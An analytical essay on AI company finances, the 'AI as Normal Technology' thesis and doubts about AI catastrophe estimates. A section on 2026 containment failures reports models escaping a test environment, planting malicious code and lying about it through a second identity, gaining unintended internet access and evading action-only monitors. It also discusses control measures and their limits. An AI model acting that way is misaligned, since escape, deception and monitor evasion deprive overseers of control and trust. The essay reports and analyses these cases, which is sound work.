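Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from investor documents and leaks. The table compares their third quarters.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
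| Operating result | −$0.6 billion | −$13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, without stock pay and some other charges | +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Commitments to future spending | $895 billion, about half of it through 2030 | $750 billion through 2030 |

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. This means that its ordinary costs, including computing and staff, were higher than its revenue. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company mainly blamed computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year deals. Its costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

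Of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss, $21.9 billion was a change in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. When a company becomes more valuable, so do its notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as an expense although no money leaves the company. Anthropic's reported loss therefore grew because its estimated value rose. Charges of this kind made up $94 billion of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

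OpenAI's losses come mostly from real operating costs. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in a quarter, though it fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. The $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion in stock pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Adding it gives the $13.5 billion that Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The comparison of revenue somewhat favors Anthropic. The technology analyst Evans (2026) noted in mid-2026 that Anthropic counted what customers paid before its cloud partners took their share, while OpenAI counted what was left afterwards.

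Zitron had expected Anthropic's profit to vanish. When a forecast of it leaked in May, he argued in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (2026) that the profit depended on a discount in May and June on the data centers Anthropic was renting from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and that Anthropic's costs would always rise in line with revenue. He was right that the profit might not last and that computing would be the reason. But the discount can't be the whole explanation, since without the donation charges Anthropic would have made an operating profit in the third quarter too. Its costs that quarter were about $1.03 for each dollar of revenue, compared with $2.16 in the leaked figures for 2025. The improvement may have stalled, though, since its adjusted margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third.

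Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason to worry about the company than its current losses. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Only $213.8 billion of that is under arrangements that it can end or whose conditions haven't yet been met. Some of the other arrangements require it to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use that capacity.

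Anthropic has about $70 billion in bills due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. From then until the end of 2030 the bills average about $116 billion a year, so revenue has to grow by about 70% to cover them, not counting staff pay. Anthropic grew 47% in one quarter, so it could manage that fairly soon. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But its plans don't leave much room for several years of flat revenue. Growth can stop suddenly, as it just has at OpenAI, where annualized revenue has stayed at about $50 billion for two months.

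### Moats and price cuts

Customers do switch between AI companies. Zitron's *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic* quotes a report on Cursor, a coding startup that made Claude its default model even though OpenAI had funded it, because one of its founders thought Claude was better at coding. OpenAI's revenue rose quickly in the quarter in which it released GPT-6, and stalled in the one in which it released GPT-6.2. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that GPT-6 won 23.9% of spending by customers who connect their own software to a model around the time of its release, while GPT-6.2 won 5.9%. OpenAI's advantage shrank that much between September and November, so it did not give the company lasting protection from competitors.

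Prices are also falling. OpenAI cut the price of its newest model to attract business customers. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), the research firm PitchBook describes a price war in which the cheapest offers don't cover the cost of serving customers, and lenders make up the difference.

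If AI models were interchangeable, competition would push prices down to roughly the cost of running them, and nobody could pay for training. But Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter despite price cuts, which took away only about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. It can charge more because many businesses think Claude is better. The skeptics are probably right that no AI company has a lasting advantage, but this means that each has to keep paying for the next model to stay ahead, not that none can make money.

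### Returns for customers

In March, Zitron quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who complained that no significant company had yet reported earning even twice what it was spending on AI. In October, Marcus wrote about a new study that described measurable financial effects as "very difficult" to identify.

The evidence on whether customers benefit from AI is weak in both directions. Customers who pay by the token can stop at any time, and they are spending more, so they must expect some benefit. That doesn't prove they get one, since companies have often spent heavily on technology that disappointed them. On the other hand, a company can rarely tell how much of its profit comes from one tool, and competition can hide a real gain. If every software company can write code more cheaply, they may all have to lower their prices, which passes the benefit to their customers.

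### Circular financing

If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. If those sales raise its share price, the chipmaker can afford to make another such investment. This isn't dishonest as long as people know about it. Carmakers also lend money to car buyers, and that works if the buyers can repay the loans with money earned elsewhere.

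The AI industry has many such arrangements. Amazon agreed to invest another $25 billion in Anthropic, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and Anthropic buys computing from Amazon. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's main investors, and in May 2026 Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at more than 70%. In *The Beginning Of History* (March 2026), Zitron cited a report that Nvidia had put down a $150 million deposit while a developer tried to sign Meta as a tenant for a data center, which would presumably hold Nvidia's chips. He also noted that SoftBank wanted to borrow $40 billion to pay for its stake in OpenAI.

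None of this means Anthropic's revenue is fake, because investments in the company don't count as revenue. But some of its customers pay with investors' money. Zitron's sources told him that Cursor, then Anthropic's largest customer, was spending more on access to models than it earned. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its revenue comes from customers like that.

The arrangements also mean one failure would hurt several companies at once. If OpenAI couldn't pay its bills, Microsoft would lose a large customer and much of the value of its investment.

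### Zitron's revenue spreadsheet

*The Beginning Of History* also accused Anthropic of misleading people about its revenue. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had stated under oath in a lawsuit against the Defense Department that the company's revenue to date exceeded $5 billion. Anthropic had been publicizing much larger "annualized" figures, which scale about a month of sales up to a year. Zitron divided each of these by 12, estimated revenue for the missing months and added everything up, getting $6.66 billion in total and $3.642 billion for 2025. He concluded that either the annualized figures were unreliable or Anthropic was calculating them in some unusual way, and that there wasn't "a chance in Hell" that it had made the $4.5 billion news outlets had reported for 2025.

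Timothy B. Lee, the reporter behind the newsletter Understanding AI, checked the spreadsheet. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, quotes what he found:

- It left out February 1–10 and counted March 1–10 twice.
- It treated the two months from August 21 to October 21 as one.
- It left out the days from October 21 to November 1.

The first two mistakes nearly cancel out. The missing month was worth roughly $420 million to $580 million at the rates Anthropic had announced, and the missing days in October were worth about $200 million. Adding both brings the 2025 total to around $4.3 billion to $4.4 billion. The prospectus later gave the actual figure as $4.585 billion, according to the research firm Sacra.

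Zitron was right that Rao's figure didn't fit the others, but he trusted the wrong figure. Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, so it must have been about $0.4 billion in 2024. Revenue for the two years totals almost exactly $5 billion. Rao may have used figures up to December, which would make the statement true but badly out of date by March. Zitron had considered a time lag like this and rejected it.

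He doesn't seem to have accepted Lee's correction. A Hacker News commenter called simianwords says he refused to fix the error, and in May he used the $6.66 billion total again. By then the total was not far off, because Anthropic's revenue up to March had been well over $6 billion, but his conclusion about 2025 was wrong.

### Why a crash would not settle the other arguments

If AI companies went bankrupt, their models would still exist. Creditors would sell the data centers and the models, and the buyers could charge less because they wouldn't have to earn back what the first owners spent. Luu argues that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless and no better model ever appeared, current models would still cause a good deal of change, and the failures would mainly affect who gets rich.

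In a 2023 essay, Marcus reasoned that if AI couldn't earn a trillion dollars a year, it probably wouldn't have the impact that people expected. But revenue is a poor guide to impact during a price war, which can ruin the companies that sell AI while making AI cheaper for everyone else.

A crash would probably slow AI development, since the companies need investors' money to train much larger models. People who fear losing control of such models might welcome the extra time. But a crash wouldn't make existing models safer, and a company short of money has a reason to cut back on safety testing. In Marcus's own scenario, criminals use AI to shut down the power grid, which they could do with a working model even if its maker never earned a profit.

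## The argument that AI will spread slowly and can be controlled like other technologies

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast the models improve, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. Their argument would still hold if AI profits boomed and models kept improving for many more years. The essay also appeared on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

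In September 2025, *AI as Normal Technology* noted that its arguments for slow spread hardly overlap with its arguments for control, so a reader can accept one claim and reject the other, as many do. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees with it about jobs but thinks the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons justifies extraordinary government action. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

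### From a new model to a changed economy

A new model changes the economy only after companies build products on it, people learn to use the products, and institutions reorganize around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed. The examples in the table come from software, a case study in Narayanan's machine learning conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
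|---|---|---|
| Methods | LLMs that can write code | Computing costs; researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | Coding agents | Costly errors; know-how that nobody has written down |
| Early use | Programmers learning which jobs to give an agent | Habits and learning time |
| Adaptation | Companies making their own software instead of buying it | Company structures, professional rules, laws |

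Narayanan's example of adaptation is speculative, since he thinks this stage has barely begun even in software. He expects it to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners first swapped steam engines for electric power but kept the old layout, which gained them little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they rebuilt factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

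Products can also take a long time to develop when mistakes do serious harm. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game harmed no one. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but a mistake on the road can kill someone, so their developers had to expand the tests gradually over more than two decades.

In medicine and criminal justice, caution slows the spread of AI further. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether they will commit a crime, and most still ran on decades-old statistical methods. The company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool to predict sepsis, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which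 point the doctor no longer needed a prediction.

The history is good evidence that old organizations change slowly, but weaker evidence about new ones, because a company that starts out with AI agents has no old layout to rebuild and can take customers from those that do. AI can also do some of the work of adaptation, such as connecting a model to a company's old databases, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Narayanan answers that many of the limits lie outside any computer. A new drug needs clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and a better model doesn't make the patients respond sooner. His answer is convincing for medicine, but much less so for software, advertising or finance.

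### Capability and power

The claim that AI can be controlled depends on a distinction between capability, which is how well a system solves tasks, and power, which is its ability to change the world. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence usually expect power to follow from capability, so they try to give AI the right goals. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather stop capable systems from getting much power, because people decide what a system may access.

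They illustrate this with the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Part of the definition covers what the system can do, such as prove unsolved theorems, and the rest covers what it is allowed to do, such as order materials and direct experiments, which depends on whoever deploys it.

They also argue that a superintelligent machine working alone should be compared with people who use AI, rather than with an unaided human brain, as is usual. People today can do far more than people in the distant past, mostly because they have better knowledge and tools, and AI is one of those tools. In chess, a human partner adds almost nothing to AI because speed matters so much, but they think few real tasks are like that.

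Public debate often treats control as a choice between trusting the model's values and having a person approve every action. The essay describes many options in between:

- Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring software can alert a person only when something unusual happens, and a circuit breaker can stop the system when it crosses a set limit.
- Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access that its task requires.
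- Designers can make actions reversible.
- A simpler and more reliable AI can watch a more capable one.

They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines.

Their follow-up essay *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) applies the distinction to AGI. Some people thought OpenAI's new model o3 was already AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that it wouldn't matter much if it was. One popular definition of AGI is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, which laboratory tests of the AI can't determine. They concluded that no level of capability will suddenly transform the economy or make AI dangerous, so governments shouldn't plan around AI reaching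 a particular level.

The distinction between capability and power is useful, but it does not hold for hacking and persuasion. A system that is good enough at either can gain power by getting access that nobody decided to give it.

### Accidents, races, misuse and misalignment

Kapoor and Narayanan think that companies will prevent most accidents out of self-interest, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and that regulation should cover the rest. They admit an exception for a company so large that its failure would cause much else to fail, for instance if its agent controlled almost every consumer device.

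An arms race, in their sense, is a competition in which careless companies or countries drive out careful ones. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners each went through one, which ended when the law made them pay for the harm they caused. In self-driving cars, the careful company, Waymo, did best. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its license, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after neglecting safety. The outcome was worse in social media, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. The authors expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They leave out military AI, a large omission because armies have the strongest reasons to deploy a system before a rival does.

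To prevent misuse, they would put most defenses outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal trying to steal passwords. Existing defenses such as spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the criminal even if a model wrote the email. Defenders can also use AI to search their own software for flaws before attackers do.

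They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of these risks, by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. In this scenario, an advanced AI acts against its users' intentions on a huge scale. The classic example is an AI told to make paperclips that seizes the world's resources to do it. They answer that a system that took instructions so literally would fail long before anyone gave it important work. For example, a robot that broke traffic laws or stole when sent to buy paperclips would soon be returned for repair.

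This works against a system that misunderstands its instructions, but much less well against one that understands them, has other goals, and behaves well while it is being watched. The authors treat such deception as an engineering problem, noting that developers already test for it, can examine a model's internals and can use other AI to catch it. This is true, but whether it is enough depends on how good the tests are compared with the model, and that could change as models improve.

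### Forecasting and persuasion

The essay predicts that AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions. The forecasting prediction assumes that chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and that good forecasters are already close to that limit.

The prediction about forecasting had held up by late 2025, though only narrowly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares LLMs with superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting events. It scores them by the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, so lower is better. In October 2025 the superforecasters' combined forecast scored 0.081 and the best LLM 0.101. The institute extrapolated that LLMs would catch up in late 2026, with a wide margin of error. LLMs would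 have to clearly beat the superforecasters to refute the prediction, because it allows AI to equal trained people.

The evidence on persuasion is worse for the essay's prediction. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a chat partner tried to steer them. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Claude was more persuasive, including when it argued for wrong answers, which cost the people it persuaded money. The human persuaders had no special training, though, and the stakes were a small bonus. The essay had already objected that tests with low stakes are weak evidence of whether an AI could talk an engineer into disabling a safety system. The results count against the prediction when small sums are at stake. Nobody has run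 the experiment with large sums, and it would be hard to do so ethically.

### How fast AI is spreading

Four years after ChatGPT came out, a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

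These figures fit the thesis fairly well. The authors have long warned against measuring adoption by how many people have access to AI or have tried it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. AI as Normal Technology pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. But use of the reasoning models rose dramatically after OpenAI made GPT-5 choose the model automatically, so the low use was partly due to a poorly designed menu rather than people's slowness to change their habits.

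Programming is the best place to look for faster change, because programmers took up AI early. In research that MIT Sloan reported on in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Narayanan gave a possible reason in his keynote. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest is deciding what to build, testing it, and taking responsibility for it afterwards. Suppose a release takes three weeks, one of them for coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, it takes about 0.36 weeks and the whole release takes 2.36 weeks. The team can then make 27% more releases (3 ÷ 2.36 = 1.27). Even if coding took no time, the increase would be only 50%.

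The close match with the measured 30% is partly luck, since 180% is the top of a range and measures activity rather than speed. By the same calculation, the limit would disappear if agents learned to decide what new software should do and to test it, because the other two weeks would then shrink too. A rewrite needs very little deciding, because the old program already specifies what the new one should do. In one such rewrite, Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, moved about 535,000 lines of it to another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

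The evidence on jobs is mixed. Narayanan argues that companies that blamed layoffs on AI were under financial pressure anyway, and that employment of radiologists has grown despite a famous prediction that AI would replace them. But the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. They attributed the gap to reduced hiring and named AI as a possible cause. A study of layoffs wouldn't include employers that only stopped hiring junior staff.

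Revenue is the strongest evidence for fast diffusion. Anthropic's was twelve times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, though it grew from a small base. Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $108 billion a year, roughly a third of one percent of US GDP, and some of that came from abroad. Anthropic's growth had also slowed, from 144% in the previous quarter to 47% in the latest. If it kept growing at 47% a quarter, its revenue alone would reach about $1.5 trillion a year by late 2028, or nearly 5% of today's US GDP. Customers are unlikely to spend that much on a technology they have barely adapted to, so two more years like the last one would be serious evidence against slow diffusion.

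### The containment failures of 2026

Evidence from the past year has been less favorable to the claim about control. Several AI systems gained access that nobody had meant to give them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted test environment and then took extra steps to publicize the escape. Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from the model's misaligned actions as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

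In another case, Mythos put malicious code on GitHub, a public site where programmers share their work. The model then passed the code off as an accidental leftover and used a second identity to vouch for that story, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which draws on a report by the UK AI Security Institute. Someone had run the code in an isolated environment, and the institute found no sign that the model escaped that environment.

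OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described its response in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, continually tests the containment with its strongest models, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

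In some ways, control worked here as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. People noticed the problem, shut things down and added the kind of safeguards the essay lists, and no catastrophe followed. OpenAI also gave up 11 days of work on its most important product in a very competitive market, which supports their view that companies have reasons to be careful.

But the essay's main defense is to limit what AI can reach, and these systems got past such limits. Least privilege works only if the software that enforces it has no holes the AI can find, and AI is getting very good at finding them. In April 2026 Mythos became the first model to complete the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. No earlier model had averaged more than 16 steps, according to CyberScoop. On December 1 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had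 taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with a good security team would therefore be harder to break into, but many organizations don't have such a team.

Monitoring, another defense in the essay, is also becoming less reliable. The UK institute reported in December that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When told to escape from weak simulated environments, they also more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models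 weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards. The essay's argument depends on nearly the opposite, since it predicts that capabilities will keep growing and that control will come from something other than their limits.

### How the authors answer the cyber evidence

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan responded to Thompson's worries by comparing AI to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited most because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan thought better AI could also help defenders most, although they expected a rough transition and considered schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They recommended strengthening such places in advance, an approach they call resilience.

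The comparison with fuzzers holds for finding flaws but not for carrying out attacks. A fuzzer can't break into a company and work its way through the network, but the agents in the UK tests did both once they were given a target.

They also concede that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organizational adoption. This creates a problem for their argument, because defenders such as hospitals usually have to find staff, test each fix and schedule downtime. So the slower AI spreads through institutions, the longer attackers have the advantage. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise warns that automated attacks will exploit years of neglected repairs.

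The record so far is mixed. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI. Five days later SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, but no mass exploitation. But AI is finding flaws much faster than people are repairing them. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers.

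### What would count against the thesis

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. The measures they named were forecasting, persuasion and how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks. Narayanan has said that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Programmers arguably have something close to that now, but in his group's tests of models released up to mid-2026, agents were still too inconsistent for errands such as changing a flight.

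The claim about decades is much harder to test, because neither four years of slow change nor a few years of fast change in one industry would settle it. "Normal" is also a broad term here, since the authors compare AI's eventual effects to those of the Industrial Revolution. They have said that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely rather than slightly wrong, which makes small discrepancies uninformative.

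In July 2026 Narayanan added a condition. *What will be left for us to work on?* defends the framework as correct unless there is a discontinuity, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. He thought AI might soon improve itself in ways that a computer can check, such as speed, but that it was nowhere near the creative leaps of great scientists. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months later. It fits the first half of his prediction because a computer could check it, but it counts somewhat against the second half because having the ideas for a proof is much harder than checking it.

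It is honest to make the framework conditional on there being no discontinuity, but this concedes a lot. People who worry about losing control of AI mostly agree that today's systems are manageable, and they fear exactly this kind of discontinuity. A framework that holds until one arrives can help a hospital or a law firm plan for the next few years, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a discontinuity is.

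## The argument that estimates of catastrophe are too weak to guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), nine months before their essay on normal technology. Estimates of this probability, known as p(doom), had already entered policy debates when the paper appeared. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called her views techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

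Skeptics who make this argument object to governments acting on forecasts of catastrophe, not to researchers or companies making them, because a government that limits what people may do has to be able to explain why. Stopping companies from releasing open models, for example, harms everyone who would have used them. An official who can't say where a 10% risk estimate came from can't justify that harm to people who reasonably doubt the figure.

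### Where a probability could come from

Most risk estimates come from past frequencies. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents. Forecasters call those similar drivers a reference class. The right reference class is less clear for rarer events. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro, for example, a forecaster could have used failed negotiations, countries leaving treaties or forced changes of currency. To estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

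They are right, but the same gap in the data also undermines very low estimates. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny probability of extinction. But that trend line would describe current AI, and people are worried about later systems.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a model of how the event would happen, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

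The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to build a model for AI anyway, by splitting the risk into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Hadshar lists the first four, which run to 2070:

- People will be able to build sufficiently powerful AI agents at an acceptable cost (65%).
- They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Agents that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
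- Some agents in use will seek power and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion (65%).

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplied together they give about 14%. Two more steps, to a permanent loss of human control, lower the estimate to about 5%. Splitting the estimate into steps makes it easy to see where two people disagree, but the inputs are still judgments. Someone who halved each of the first four figures would get 0.8% instead of 14%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a risk of 1.6% and warned that such averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

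### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That leaves expert judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence about it is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams over four stages and wrote down their reasons, with prizes for good explanations.

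In 2022, the institute could not reward forecasters for being right about 2100, so on the distant questions it rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The table shows the median forecasts about AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

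| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Opinions also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

The two sides' median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 still differed by a factor of eight after months in which participants had good reasons to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side persuaded the other much. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when nobody will soon prove them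 wrong. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the estimates largely reflect what people believed beforehand.

The disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters isn't evidence that the lower estimate is right. The two groups also differ in more than expertise. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risks.

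Different expectations about how soon powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do or how people would respond.

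Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusted these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that specialists forecast worse. Some of the tournament's short-range questions have since been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These results weaken the case for preferring superforecasters on AI. But over all 38 settled questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy barely correlated with how much risk they saw by 2100.

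The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected by the wording, but the institute had not tested this.

### Why good forecasters are hard to identify

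People usually judge forecasters by their past forecasts, but this hardly works for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. The Brier score, which ForecastBench averages, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The first forecaster's penalty is 0.001² = 0.000001 and the second's is 0.01² = 0.0001, a difference of about 0.0001.

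Now suppose both forecast an election, and the first gives the winner 60% while the second gives 61%. The first scores 0.40² = 0.1600 and the second 0.39² = 0.1521. The second forecaster's score is better by 0.0079, about 80 times the difference made by their tenfold disagreement about the rare event. Someone could therefore overstate every small risk by a factor of ten and still have the better record.

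The fact that the event did not happen is weak evidence for the first forecaster over the second. The first gave a probability of 0.999 that it would not happen and the second gave 0.99, so the outcome favors the first by a ratio of only 1.009. It would take about 330 independent events with the same forecasts, none of which happened, to favor the first by 20 to 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score, two common scoring rules. These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either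 rule. The tournament had 172, so their conclusion still holds.

Their claim that scoring rules push estimates upward is weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of the range. But the rule rewards forecasters for giving the average of the probabilities they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each is. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should say about 0.5%. That is far above the lower figure, but it is also the right number to use in a decision.

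### Thorstad's version of the doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad has spent years looking for the arguments behind such figures, and his blog series "Exaggerating the risks" has examined estimates of the risk from climate change, AI (in Carlsmith's report) and pandemics. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, reviewed all the support that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* offers for a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. He found familiar facts about laboratory leaks and the Soviet weapons program, but very little argument connecting them to the 1 in 30 figure. He also complains that people forget how small a probability can be. Most events have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilization, and often far less, so he wants an unusually strong argument for a figure like Ord's.

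Thorstad goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who think nobody can justify a probability for catastrophe. He starts from a very low one and asks others to give him reasons to raise it. That is a sensible default for an event picked at random, but less so for AI, since companies are trying to build systems that far exceed human abilities.

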